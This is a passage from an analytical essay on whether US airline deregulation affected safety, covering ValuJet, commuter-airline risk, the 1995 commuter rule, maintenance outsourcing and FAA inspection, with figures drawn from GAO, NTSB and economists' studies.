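ValuJet began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. In October 1994, FAA inspectors found 35 violations at the airline. One aircraft had made more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line, and another had flown with broken locks on its cargo doors. The fine for these two violations was $8,500. In September 1995, inspectors found 58 more violations. GAO calculated that, up to the end of 1994, ValuJet's incident rate was 40 percent above the average for new large airlines, but the FAA had inspected it only about a third as often as the others.

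On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. The fire started in a load of chemical oxygen generators, canisters that supply oxygen to passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when they operate. ValuJet's maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had removed them from other aircraft. According to AVweb's *Close-Up*, SabreTech's workers did not fit the safety caps that prevent the canisters from going off, and a stock clerk labelled them "empty". Workers then loaded the canisters into the forward cargo hold.

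The hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher because its design relied on a fire running out of air, but the generators produced their own oxygen. The NTSB concluded that a warning device would have alerted the pilots sooner and given them more time to land.

The NTSB blamed SabreTech for mishandling the generators, ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractor, and the FAA. ValuJet had no authority to carry hazardous materials. The NTSB thought SabreTech's workers might not have mishandled the generators if ValuJet had made sure they knew this, according to *ValuJet Flight 592*, an account of the crash by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, said "the entire system there to protect the public failed", Ramon Lopez reported in *Flight International*.

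After the crash, the FAA inspected ValuJet intensively for 30 days and found maintenance problems throughout the airline. ValuJet agreed in June to stop flying and resumed on September 30 with a much smaller fleet. The FAA's review of its safety work recommended monitoring every new airline more closely for at least its first five years.

ValuJet is better evidence for the critics than Air Florida. It grew very fast, contracted out its heavy maintenance to keep costs low, and flew aircraft with defects it should have repaired. Inspectors had recorded many of these problems before the fatal crash. But established airlines also used contractors, and their cargo holds could legally lack smoke detectors too, so the same canisters could have caused a fire on one of their aircraft. The long list of faults found after the crash does not show that ValuJet was unusual, because inspectors had never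 examined most other airlines so thoroughly. The FAA's special audits in 1984 led to large fines for some of the best-known airlines. The best evidence that ValuJet was worse than its rivals is its high incident rate before the crash.

### How many deaths?

Savage estimated the extra deaths from new airlines the same way he did for airlines in financial trouble. The new airlines made 145,000 departures a year, which would lead to about 2.6 deaths a year at the average rate for large airlines. He assumed that the new airlines' death rate was 50 percent higher, which adds 1.3 deaths a year.

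The estimate depends heavily on that 50 percent, which Savage took from his combined figures for accidents and incidents, most of which were incidents. GAO found that among large airlines, the new ones had 4.5 times the accident rate of the established ones. If deaths rose in the same proportion, the estimate would be about nine extra deaths a year. The three crashes in Higgins's thesis killed 103 passengers in eight years, or about 13 a year, and most of those deaths would not have occurred at the established airlines' rate. A plausible range is from one or two extra deaths a year to about ten, and a single crash can change a decade's annual average by several deaths. Even the high end is small for an industry that carried hundreds of millions of passengers a year.

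The estimate also doesn't account for any effect the new airlines had on the safety of established ones. If established airlines spent less on safety to match the newcomers' fares, as Nance claimed, comparing the two groups would not show the decline, because both would have become less safe.

### A longer record

*Airlines as Baseball Players* (2006) compares the safety of airlines on US domestic jet flights from 1983 to 2002. It measures how often each airline had a life-threatening emergency and how well it recovered, so it counts dangerous failures that ended in a safe landing as well as those that killed people. The established airlines were about as safe as one another, and the results did not show that they were safer than the new entrants.

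The period includes the Midwest Express and ValuJet crashes but begins a year after Air Florida's. It is also long enough, at 20 years, for new airlines to gain experience or go out of business. If the extra risk is concentrated in an airline's second to fifth years, as GAO's figures suggest, an average over its whole life would hide much of it. New airlines could therefore be riskier while they are growing fastest and still have long-run records similar to those of established airlines.

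## Were passengers moved from jets to commuter planes at greater risk?

Many passengers moved from jets to commuter planes faced greater risk, especially in the first years after 1978. In the late 1970s, flying on a commuter airline was at least six times as risky as flying on a large jet airline. But the commuter airlines that replaced jets were much safer than commuter airlines in general, and by the mid-1990s the extra risk per boarding was about 20 to 46 percent.

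### Why the jets left

The CAB had made airlines keep flying unprofitable routes, many of them to small towns. Once airlines could leave, they moved their jets to busier and longer routes, where the jets earned far more. Commuter airlines took over the short routes with small propeller aircraft. They had been doing this before 1978 wherever a jet airline pulled out, so deregulation sped up a change already under way, according to *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1987).

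Many towns resented the switch from jets to commuter planes because jet service was a mark of status. Oster recalls that some people seized on concerns about the safety of small-town flights as a reason to reverse deregulation.

Oster and Zorn found 55 communities where commuter airlines replaced jets between 1978 and 1986. On the 60 routes that served them, the average number of weekday flights rose from 2.9 to 6.3. The average number of stops on the way to the nearest large hub fell from 0.59 to 0.30.

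### A sixfold gap

Savage says that commuter airlines were at least six times as risky as large jet airlines in the late 1970s "by any measure". In Oster and Zorn's figures, commuter airlines had 2.65 passenger deaths per million boardings in 1970–78, about six times the 0.42 for the established jet airlines. Frequent claims that commuter airlines were 10 to 30 times as dangerous were based on deaths per passenger mile, which exaggerates the risk of short flights. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, told commuter airlines at a safety symposium in 1980 that their record was unacceptable "no matter how you cook or juggle the statistics".

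The FAA had already rewritten Part 135 in 1978. The new version brought pilots' qualifications closer to those at jet airlines, required more thorough maintenance and training, and was stricter about which equipment had to work and when a flight could continue. The FAA later described the rewrite as a response to the 1978 Act, but Oster says it completed work the agency had begun in the early 1970s for other reasons. If he is right, most of the benefit would have come without deregulation.

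Oster's figures show which commuter airlines improved:

| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest commuter airlines | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |
| All commuter airlines | 2.65 | 1.27 | 0.38 |

The death rate at the 20 largest airlines hardly changed at first. Oster and Zorn think this is because they were already doing most of what the new rules required. At the smaller airlines, the rate fell by more than 60 percent. Across the industry, deaths from equipment failure fell from 1.07 to 0.35 per million boardings and deaths from pilot error from 0.46 to 0.05, which is what better maintenance and training should achieve. But the smallest airlines made no further progress after 1985. Many of the new rules did not apply to aircraft with nine or fewer seats, which the smallest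 airlines were the most likely to fly.

Commuter airlines also replaced their aircraft. In a turboprop, a turbine like a jet engine's drives the propeller. A piston engine works like a car's and has far more moving parts to maintain. Savage gives the makeup of the commuter fleet:

| Commuter fleet (Savage) | 1978 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | 1,195 | 2,170 |
| Piston aircraft | 74% | 26% |
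| Turboprops | 23% | 72% |
| Jets | 3% | 2% |
| Passenger miles in aircraft with under 20 seats | 80% | 21% |
| Passenger miles in aircraft with over 40 seats | 7% | 31% |

Savage considers the new aircraft the main reason for the improvement. Deregulation probably helped, because the extra traffic gave commuter airlines a reason to buy larger aircraft. Passengers in towns that had never had jets may have become safer as a result. The effects of the new aircraft and the new rules are hard to separate, but the timing gives some evidence. The smaller airlines improved soon after the new rules, while the largest improved only in the later 1980s, when Oster says their equipment was getting better.

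### The commuters that replaced the jets

The average risk for all commuter airlines overstates the risk to passengers in towns that had just lost jet service, because the smallest and most dangerous operators rarely took over those routes. On 55 of the 60 routes, the replacement was either one of the 20 largest commuter airlines or one of the next 30 with a code-sharing agreement. Under code-sharing, a major airline sells a commuter airline's flights as its own.

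Oster and Zorn compared these commuter airlines with the jet airlines they replaced. On 45 of the 60 routes, the jets had belonged to "local service" airlines, which the government had begun licensing in 1944 to serve small communities. The local service airlines had 0.65 deaths per million boardings in 1970–78, almost the same rate as the 20 largest commuter airlines. Oster and Zorn concluded that the switch had not made small-town passengers substantially less safe.

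But jets also became safer, so comparing commuter airlines with the jets of the 1970s understates the commuters' relative risk. In 1979–85 the established jet airlines had 0.30 deaths per million boardings, while the 20 largest commuter airlines had 0.67, more than twice as many. The local service airlines had almost no deaths, though a single crash would have changed that. A passenger who switched to a large commuter airline in 1981 was probably about as safe as on a jet in 1975, but less safe than on a jet in 1981. By 1986–88 the largest commuters' rate was below the 0.27 that Savage uses for large airlines in the late 1980s, although three years is a short time to measure such rare events.

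### Six times as risky, or 20 percent?

In Savage's figures for 1992–96, Part 135 airlines were almost six times as risky as Part 121 airlines per passenger mile but only 46 percent riskier per boarding, because cruising adds little risk. According to Oster, cruising takes up 57 percent of flight time but accounts for only 6 percent of both accidents and deaths. Takeoff and the first part of the climb take up 2 percent of the time and account for 19 percent of deaths.

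Even boardings are an imperfect measure, because a passenger who stays aboard through an intermediate stop counts as one boarding but goes through an extra landing and takeoff. Clinton Oster, John Strong and Kurt Zorn adjusted the comparison for this in 1992, and Savage applied their correction to his own figures.

The old jet service to small towns averaged 0.59 stops, or 1.59 takeoffs, per trip, while the commuter flights that replaced it averaged 1.30 takeoffs. To account for the difference, Savage raised the jets' risk by 22 percent, from 0.26 to about 0.32 deaths per million boardings. The commuter figure was 0.38, which is 20 percent higher than the adjusted jet figure.

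The correction is approximate because it assumes that an average Part 121 boarding in the 1990s involved 1.30 takeoffs. If the true number was lower, each jet takeoff was riskier than the calculation implies, and the gap was smaller than 20 percent. But jets might have made fewer stops by the 1990s even if they had kept serving small towns, which would make the gap larger.

### Savage's estimate of the deaths

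Savage multiplied the difference in risk by the number of passengers who had to switch. That number is unknown, so he set a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, he assumed that 8.5 million boardings a year had moved from jets to commuter planes in the early 1980s and that the number never grew. For the upper limit, he assumed that without deregulation, commuter planes would have kept their mid-1970s market share of 0.5 percent, instead of reaching 1.3 to 1.5 percent.

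| Yearly averages (Savage) | 1980–84 | 1985–89 | 1990–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 135 deaths per million boardings | 1.15 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Part 121 deaths per million boardings | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Boardings switched, lower limit | 8.5 million | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |
| Boardings switched, upper limit | 8.5 million | 14.2 million | 20.2 million |
| Extra deaths, lower limit | 8 | 5 | 3 |
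| Extra deaths, upper limit | 8 | 9 | 7 |

For example, the lower limit for 1990–96 is 8.5 million boardings a year times an extra risk of 0.35 deaths per million, or about three deaths a year. Over the 17 years, the lower and upper limits total 89 and 136 deaths, or 5.2 and 8 a year. This is more than Savage's estimates for financial distress and new airlines combined.

The upper limit is probably too high. Savage used the average risk for all Part 135 airlines, but the ones that replaced jets were safer. Using Oster's rate of 0.67 for the 20 largest commuter airlines lowers the figure for 1980–84 from eight deaths a year to about four. The upper limit also treats all the extra growth in commuter flying as passengers taken from jets, but the more frequent flights also attracted people who would otherwise have driven (see "How many lives did cheaper fares save by taking people off the road?").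 And since commuter planes were already replacing jets before 1978, some of these passengers would have switched even without deregulation.

### One level of safety

By 1993, airlines flying aircraft with 60 or fewer seats carried over 50 million passengers a year, about half of them under the less strict rules of Part 135. Many had bought their tickets from a major airline. According to GAO, code-sharing agreements grew from about 10 in 1983 to about 63 in 1987, when commuter airlines that had one carried 90 percent of all commuter passengers. Someone who booked with Northwest or United could therefore fly part of the trip under Part 135 without realising it.

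A series of crashes drew attention to commuter safety. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) counted 14 fatal accidents on commuter and commuter training flights between December 1991 and January 1994, which killed 56 people. AVweb reported that an American Eagle turboprop crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994, killing 68, and that another American Eagle aircraft crashed near Raleigh, North Carolina, that December, killing 15. The Roselawn aircraft had more than 30 seats and was already flying under Part 121, so stricter rules for small aircraft could not have prevented the deadliest of these crashes.

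An NTSB study begun in February 1994 found that the accident rate of commuter airlines had fallen by three-quarters since 1980 but was still twice that of domestic Part 121 airlines. Some of the difference was outside the airlines' control, because commuter aircraft fly lower, where they can't always avoid bad weather, and use airports with poorer landing aids.

Other problems were easier to fix. Part 135 let an airline cut a pilot's rest to eight hours in exchange for a longer rest later. The FAA had meant this for unexpected delays, but many airlines planned their schedules around it. Some pilots also had to do training flights after a full day of carrying passengers.

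Part 121 airlines needed a licensed dispatcher to plan each flight with the captain and authorise it, but Part 135 airlines did not. On stops of 15 minutes or less, commuter pilots calculated the fuel and the aircraft's weight and balance themselves, often while overseeing the baggage. Newly hired captains and first officers told the NTSB they feared that delays would count against them.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA apply Part 121 to all scheduled aircraft with 20 or more seats, and Part 121 or its equivalent "wherever possible" to those with 10 to 19. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Same Standards Urged for Small, Large Airlines*, the FAA agreed immediately, and the Air Line Pilots Association had been campaigning for "one level of safety" for months.

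### What the 1995 rule required

The FAA's final rule, *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (December 1995), required scheduled airlines flying aircraft with 10 to 30 seats to meet Part 121's standards. Airlines had until 1997 to comply with most of it. They needed dispatchers, a safety director, longer operating manuals, weather radar, and breathing equipment to protect pilots from smoke. Mechanics had to have a day off each week or the equivalent over a month. Pilots had to retire at 60, as at the large airlines, though the FAA delayed this until 1999.

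The agency estimated the cost at $118 million over 15 years, or $75 million in present value, which discounts costs that fall in later years. This would add an average of 62 cents to a one-way ticket on aircraft with 10 to 19 seats, and 30 cents on those with 20 to 30. Dispatchers were the largest expense, at $43 million.

The FAA had first proposed a stricter version, with an estimated cost of $275 million over 10 years. Many older aircraft could not meet Part 121's takeoff standards with a full load. At a typical Midwestern airport, a fully loaded Beech 1900-C needed 4,700 feet of runway under Part 135, but 5,900 feet under international standards close to those of Part 121. Airlines warned that they would switch to nine-seat aircraft, which would remain under Part 135. The FAA took this seriously because such aircraft had 14 times the accident rate of commuter aircraft with 10 to 15 seats.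 It gave the older models 15 years to meet the takeoff standards.

The rule also left scheduled propeller aircraft with nine or fewer seats, single-engine aircraft, helicopters and on-demand charters under Part 135. The International Airline Passengers Association objected that people on the smallest aircraft would have the least protection. Operators in Alaska and Hawaii did not have to install weather radar, and any airline could ask for a temporary exemption if its passengers had no other service.

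### Did the rule work?

The FAA forecast that the rule could prevent up to 67 accidents over 15 years. Over roughly the previous decade, it had found 3.2 accidents per million departures for Part 135 aircraft with 10 to 19 seats, 1.7 for those with 20 to 30 seats, and 1.3 for Part 121 aircraft with 31 to 60 seats. It estimated that closing the whole gap between the Part 135 and Part 121 rates would be worth $350 million in present value, and that the rule would pay for itself if it closed 21 percent of the gap.

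This forecast is a best case for the rule. The FAA admitted that it did not know how much of the gap the rule would close, and that some of the gap came from the kind of flying commuter airlines did. It also expected two other measures, on pilot training and on rest, to help prevent the same 67 accidents. Opponents of the rule said that pilot error had caused the recent crashes and that better training was the solution. One safety expert told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that he doubted the rule would have a major impact, because commuter aircraft would still take off and land often and fly below the clouds.

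The NTSB's *Commuter Category Airline Safety* later listed the problem among those the government had dealt with and said, "We are Safer." This claim is hard to check from the accident figures because the rule changed which aircraft each category covers. Savage expected more than 98 percent of commuter flying to come under Part 121 from 1997. After that date, the Part 135 accident rate for scheduled flights mostly covers very small aircraft, and the former commuters' accidents are counted in the much larger Part 121 total. A researcher would have to follow the same airlines or aircraft types across the change to measure its effect.

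The 1995 rule's effect on service is just as hard to isolate. A report for Congress, *Commuter and Large Air Carriers* (1995), warned that the cost of stricter rules could make some commuter airlines cut flights or close, and that some small towns might lose service. The FAA expected few, if any, airlines to give up commuter flying. Regional airlines then replaced many turboprops with small jets, which Oster attributes to passengers' preferences and the age of the turboprops. If a town too small to fill a 50-seat jet lost its flights, the rule may have been only part of the reason.

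### Regional airlines and the Colgan Air crash

Commuter airlines became known as regional airlines as they grew, and most now fly under a major airline's brand. Regional jets also took over routes from the major airlines' larger jets, which again raised the question of whether passengers were moving to riskier airlines. Oster's main short-term worry was that regional pilots were less experienced. GAO had already reported in 1988 that commuter airlines had lost many of their experienced pilots.

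In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop flying as Continental Connection crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The NTSB found that the captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. Colgan already operated under Part 121, the same rules as major airlines, but this had not ensured that its pilots were as well prepared as theirs. In 2010 Congress passed a law that led the FAA to raise the minimum experience for airline first officers from 250 flight hours to 1,500, with lower limits for some military pilots and graduates of aviation degree programmes.

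### Charters that fly like airlines

The higher minimum made the distinction between Part 121 and Part 135 matter more. Under the federal rules on "public charters", a company can hire an aircraft and sell its seats individually. The FAA treats these flights as on-demand if the aircraft has no more than 30 seats, so they can operate under Part 135 even when they follow a published timetable. JSX, a Texas company, uses this arrangement to fly 30-seat jets between private terminals, and its first officers don't need 1,500 hours. SkyWest, a large regional airline, applied to use the same arrangement to serve small towns.

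The Air Line Pilots Association, American Airlines and Southwest asked the FAA to close what they called a loophole. They argued that passengers on scheduled flights should have the same protection however the flights are classified. JSX replied that it exceeds Part 135's safety requirements and that its opponents want to stifle competition. Both sides have a financial interest. The large airlines compete with JSX, and the union's members benefit when pilots are scarce. In June 2024 the FAA said it would propose changing the definitions that allow these flights and study whether a new kind of permit could let aircraft with 10 to 30 seats fly scheduled services under Part 135.

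Accident data do not yet show whether such charters are more dangerous than regional airlines. In 2024 the NTSB published a review of more than 500 accidents under Part 135 between 2010 and 2022. *Safety Vulnerabilities* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the review led the board to recommend changes to dispatching, record-keeping and data collection. Dispatching was also one of the board's main concerns about commuter airlines in 1994. AVweb's *NTSB Safety Investigation Targets Part 135 Operators* notes that the review covered air tours, air ambulances and small charter companies as well as commuters. Their accidents are a poor guide to the risk of flying on a two-pilot jet on a regular route.

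## Did maintenance and government inspection keep up?

After 1978 airlines ran their engines longer between overhauls, but an economist who studied the histories of 42 engines found no increase in failures. Government inspection did fall behind. The number of large airlines more than doubled while the FAA's staff kept shrinking until 1984, and auditors were still finding missed inspections two decades later.

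### Longer between overhauls

By 1986 deregulation had pushed down maintenance spending across the industry, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines flying lower on maintenance*. Airlines said they had become more efficient, and critics said the airlines were skimping. Spending figures can't show who was right, because efficiency and skimping both lower spending. An engine's service history is better evidence, because it records how long the airline waited to overhaul the engine and whether the engine failed first.

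Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, used engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney, which according to Rose covered 42 engines at seven airlines. He found that engines ran significantly longer between major overhauls after deregulation. Deregulation still made a significant difference in his model of the time between overhauls, which allowed for other things that affect when an engine goes to the shop.

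To see whether the engines had become less reliable, he used a logit model, which estimates how different factors change the chance of a yes-or-no event. The event here was an engine shutting down in flight. The general form of such a model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × DEREG + other factors

p is the probability of a shutdown. As in Rose's trend equation, DEREG marks the years after deregulation, so a positive b would mean that engines had become less reliable. Kennet found no increase in shutdowns as a result of deregulation. He suggests that airlines timed their overhauls better, and perhaps did better work at each one while paying less attention to minor problems in between.

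Kennet (1994), in *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance (replication data)*, went on to ask whether airlines were minimising their costs. An airline can keep running an engine and risk a failure, or pay for an overhaul and start again with an engine that is almost as good as new. In simplified form, its choice is:

V(h) = the smaller of [c + p(h) × F + β × V(h + 1)] and [R + V(0)]

V(h) is the lowest expected cost of running an engine that has flown h hours since its last overhaul. An hour's normal running costs c, the chance of failure in that hour is p(h), a failure costs F, and an overhaul costs R. The factor β is slightly below 1, so future costs count a little less than present ones. The airline keeps flying the engine as long as the expected cost of doing so, including future costs, is lower than that of overhauling it now.

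Kennet found that this kind of model did not fit the engine histories before deregulation but did fit them afterwards. Since the intervals between overhauls also got longer, airlines had probably been overhauling engines earlier than cost alone would justify. Critics said competition would remove this sort of margin, and airlines apparently did remove it. The margin does not seem to have made these engines much more reliable. But 42 engines from one manufacturer are a small sample for an event as rare as a shutdown, so Kennet could have missed a modest increase in shutdowns.

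Longer maintenance intervals can be dangerous for other parts of an aircraft. In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard, after a screw mechanism that moves part of the tail wore out for lack of grease. The NTSB found that the airline's longer intervals between lubrications and between checks for wear, and the FAA's approval of both, contributed to the crash.

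Oster and Zorn sorted accidents by the event that started each one. Rose reports that between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the established airlines' total accident rate fell by 54 percent, and their rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent. Accidents were becoming rarer anyway, but if airlines had been skimping on maintenance, accidents that began with equipment failures should have fallen more slowly than those with other causes. The figures stop in 1985, so they would not include damage that took ten years to appear.

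Competition did not immediately drive down mechanics' pay at the big airlines. Firm-level data in *The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics* show only small changes in real wages at the old trunk airlines, but suggest that 5,000 to 7,000 maintenance jobs moved from them to smaller airlines. The bigger shift came later, when airlines increasingly contracted maintenance out to other companies.

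### How a repair station works

A repair station is an outside company that the FAA has certified to maintain aircraft. To be certified, it must show that it has the equipment, staff, manufacturers' instructions and inspection system to do the work to FAA standards. Some stations overhaul engines or landing gear, and others do "heavy checks", which involve taking an aircraft apart and can last up to seven weeks.

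An airline remains responsible for maintenance it contracts out. The law firm Holland & Knight (2008) notes that an FAA circular lists responsibility for third-party maintenance as one of the ten elements of an airline's maintenance programme. *Air Carriers' Outsourcing of Aircraft Maintenance* (2008), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, describes a repair station as "an extension of the air carrier's maintenance organization".

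An airline audits a station before signing a contract and periodically afterwards. The station's mechanics follow the airline's maintenance manual rather than the station's own. For heavy checks, the airline also keeps a full-time representative at the station. FAA inspectors who oversee the airline check that the station follows the airline's manual, while inspectors from the local FAA office check that the station meets the requirements of its own certificate. In some countries, including Germany and France, the national aviation authority does much of the certificate inspection for the FAA.

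Auditors found that two airline audits and two FAA inspections had all missed serious weaknesses at one repair station that did heavy checks. Another airline discovered them when it inspected the station before signing a contract, and the station then stopped work for more than a month to fix them. Problems at a shared station can therefore go unfixed until a careful customer inspects it.

### How much work went outside

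Airlines had long used repair stations before the practice grew in the 1990s. The table combines figures that Calvin Scovel, the DOT inspector general, gave a Senate subcommittee in 2007 with figures from the 2008 audit. Each column covers nine large airlines, though not exactly the same nine.

| Year | Maintenance spending that went to outside companies | Heavy checks that outside companies did |
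|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 37% | no figure |
| 1999 | 45% | no figure |
| 2003 | 51% | 34% |
| 2005 | 62% | 57% |
| 2007 | 64% | 71% |

GAO gave higher early figures, 37 percent in 1990 and 46 percent in 1996, probably because it also counted smaller airlines. Airlines differed widely in 2002, when Alaska Airlines outsourced 79 percent of its maintenance and United 33 percent, according to a news report that the rail union BLET republished.

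Airlines outsourced mainly to save money. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of Air Carriers' Use of Aircraft Repair Stations* (2003) reports that airlines could cut costs by 30 to 40 percent because repair stations paid lower wages. The airlines also avoided the expense of keeping specialised tools and staff. Many sent engines back to the manufacturer, which knew them best. Outsourcing of heavy checks grew fastest after 2003, just after the big airlines had suffered record losses. This fits the critics' view of how competition affects maintenance, but it happened 25 years after the Act, following a recession and the attacks of September 2001.

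### Air Midwest flight 5481

The clearest case of contracted maintenance leading to a crash was Air Midwest flight 5481 on January 8, 2003. The Beech 1900D, flying as US Airways Express, pitched up sharply just after takeoff from Charlotte, North Carolina, stalled, and hit a hangar, killing all 21 people aboard.

Shortly before the crash, a mechanic in Huntington, West Virginia, had adjusted the cables that move the elevator, the part of the tail that raises and lowers the nose. He set them wrongly, so the pilots could push the nose down only about half as far as normal. The aircraft then made several flights without trouble. On the flight from Charlotte, it carried too much weight toward the tail, and the pilots could not bring the nose down.

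Air Midwest had hired Raytheon Aerospace to handle the maintenance at Huntington, and Raytheon Aerospace got its mechanics from another contractor. The mechanic had never done this job on a Beech 1900D. He skipped steps that would have revealed his mistake, and the Raytheon Aerospace inspector who was training him also approved the finished work. The NTSB listed several contributing causes, including the inspector's failure to catch the error, Air Midwest's failure to supervise the work and the FAA's poor oversight of the airline's maintenance.

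Like ValuJet, Air Midwest was legally responsible for work that it was not watching closely. But its own mechanics could also have skipped steps, and their trainer could have approved the work. The second contractor made supervision harder, though nobody knows whether the crash would have happened without that contractor.

### Does outsourcing cause accidents?

The evidence does not show that outsourcing raised accident rates. A presentation by the FAA (2007) charted the fatal accident rate against the outsourced share of maintenance spending for 1995 to 2005. That share rose from 37 percent in 1996 to 62 percent in 2005, while fatal accidents became much rarer. But new equipment and better training were also making flying safer, so the two trends are weak evidence of whether outsourcing helped or harmed safety.

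A better test would compare airlines that outsourced a lot of maintenance with airlines that outsourced little. Rose's study and the later ones on profits and accidents didn't do this, although some of them found fewer accidents at airlines that spent more on maintenance. Outsourcing makes maintenance spending harder to interpret, because an airline that pays a third less for the same overhaul appears to be doing less maintenance. *A literary survey on the U.S. airline maintenance outsourcing* (Jin and Lu, 2023) discusses the technological, economic and political aspects of the practice.

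For a 2003 audit, auditors visited 21 repair stations and found problems at 18, such as mechanics using wrong parts, outdated manuals or badly calibrated tools. The problems were similar in type and extent at American and foreign stations. The auditors did not inspect airlines' own workshops in the same way, so the audit does not show whether repair stations did worse work than airlines. They did note that FAA teams had earlier found fuel and hydraulic leaks on aircraft while reviewing airlines' maintenance programmes.

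Auditors established that FAA inspections had not shifted to outside repair shops along with the maintenance work. In fiscal 2002, the FAA inspectors for one airline made 400 inspections of its in-house maintenance and 7 of its outside repair stations, although 44 percent of its maintenance spending went to outside shops. In 2008, the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that inspectors had not visited one foreign engine shop until five years after the FAA approved it for an airline's use. The shop had worked on 39 of the 53 engines repaired for that airline. Another inspector found serious errors affecting 24 nose landing gears but did not enter them in the FAA's database, where other inspectors could have seen them.

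The FAA also did not know where all the work was going. It asked airlines to name their ten main providers of major maintenance but did not require them to answer. Scovel told the Senate that all 19 airlines whose lists his auditors checked also used facilities with no FAA certificate. The auditors counted more than 1,400 such facilities, and the FAA had not known that some were making critical repairs. By 2013 the FAA had a system for directing inspectors to the riskiest repair stations, but risk determined fewer than half of the items they inspected, and the system did not cover foreign stations, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Continues To Face Challenges in Implementing a Risk-Based Approach* (2013).

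### Repairs abroad

*The Impact of Offshoring Aircraft Maintenance to Foreign Repair Stations* (2018) describes how the FAA changed its rules in the 1980s to let airlines send aircraft abroad for maintenance even if those aircraft flew only within the United States. The report comes from TWU Local 514, a union whose mechanics compete with foreign stations for the work. The 1978 Act did not require the change, since this was a safety rule, but fare competition gave airlines a strong reason to send maintenance abroad. By 2007 foreign stations did 27 percent of the heavy checks that nine large airlines outsourced, or about 19 percent of all their heavy checks.

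Scovel set out the differences between the rules for American and foreign stations as they were in 2007:

| Rule in 2007 | American stations | Foreign stations |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | No expiry date | Renewal every one or two years |
| Payment to the FAA | None | Fees for certification and renewal |
| Proof of customers with US aircraft or parts | Not needed | Needed |
| Drug and alcohol testing | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
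| Supervisors and staff who approve repairs | Must hold FAA certificates | Need training and qualifications, but not FAA certificates |
| US security rules | Apply at commercial airports | Do not apply |

Two of these differences have since narrowed. In 2014 the Transportation Security Administration issued security rules for both American and foreign stations, almost ten years after the deadline Congress had set. In December 2024 the FAA issued a rule extending drug and alcohol testing to foreign workers who maintain aircraft for Part 121 airlines, and gave the stations until December 2027 to comply. In 2025 the FAA's rules still contained the differences in certificates, fees and staff qualifications.

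Foreign stations have to renew their certificates, and their own governments also regulate them, so they are not simply under looser control. Scovel mentioned one country where mechanics must have at least 48 months of experience, compared with 30 for an FAA certificate. Inspection by foreign authorities worked less well. In 2003 auditors found that 14 of the 16 files those authorities had sent to the FAA were incomplete or incomprehensible. When FAA inspectors checked one station that a foreign authority had already inspected, they found 45 deficiencies.

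### Fewer inspectors for more airlines

Before deregulation, the CAB kept new airlines out, so the FAA had a stable number of airlines to inspect. Afterward, its workload depended on how many people wanted to start an airline. Savage cites an estimate that the FAA had four inspectors per airline in 1978 and 1.5 in 1985. If the estimate uses his counts of 60 and 148 large jet airlines, it implies about 240 inspectors in 1978 and 220 in 1985, so growth in the number of airlines explains most of the fall in the ratio. The ratio overstates the decline in supervision of a typical flight, because many of the new airlines had only a few aircraft.

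Even a small new airline takes a lot of an inspector's time, because the FAA has to approve its manuals, training and aircraft before it can fly. The stricter Part 135 rules of 1978 added similar work at the commuter airlines. FAA staff numbers fell from the early 1970s until January 1984. The agency later admitted that it had left routine checks of airlines' operations and maintenance "mostly undone" to keep up with certification.

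After its 1984 safety audits, the FAA imposed large fines, including $1.5 million on American in 1985 and $9.5 million on Eastern in 1987. The fines show that inspectors found violations at established airlines, but do not show whether those airlines had become worse since 1978. In 1985 the FAA also began setting a minimum number of annual inspections for each airline.

Savage thinks that inspection from 1978 to 1984 was clearly inadequate, yet he sees nothing unusual in the accident figures for those years. He doubts that anyone will ever know how close the country came to more crashes. The accident rate does not show that inspection was unnecessary, because accidents per departure stopped falling in about 1980. Any harm from weak inspection could also have been slow to appear, because airlines still had the pilots, aircraft and maintenance habits of the regulated years.

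### Inspection after ValuJet

Adding inspectors did not fix the weaknesses in FAA inspection. Savage counts 31 GAO reports from 1985 to 1996 that criticised it. Mary Schiavo, a former DOT inspector general, blamed the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it, which she thought had made the agency too friendly with airlines. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation after the 1996 ValuJet crash.

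For more than 30 years, FAA inspectors had mainly checked whether airlines were following the rules, for instance by examining an aircraft or a pilot's records. In 1998 the agency introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS) for large airlines, under which inspectors check whether an airline's own systems would catch a problem. They collect data on how the airline trains pilots or supervises contractors, judge which weaknesses are the most likely and the most serious, and plan their visits accordingly. They are supposed to revise the plan if the airline changes. An inspector who found a ValuJet aircraft with a leaking hydraulic line might previously have fined the airline, but under ATOS should also ask why its mechanics kept letting the aircraft fly.

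The new method needed more people. According to Groff (2008), *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, an NTSB staff report, the FAA at first lacked the resources to apply ATOS to every airline. It began with ten large airlines and in 1999 created an interim system for the others, which combined some of the new risk analysis with the old fixed number of inspections. By 2005, 582 inspectors covered the 15 airlines under ATOS, about 39 per airline, and 495 covered the other 112, about four per airline. The largest airlines have far more aircraft to inspect, but the airlines outside ATOS included most new and small ones, where accident studies find the clearest effects of inexperience and lost profits.

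### Watching airlines in trouble

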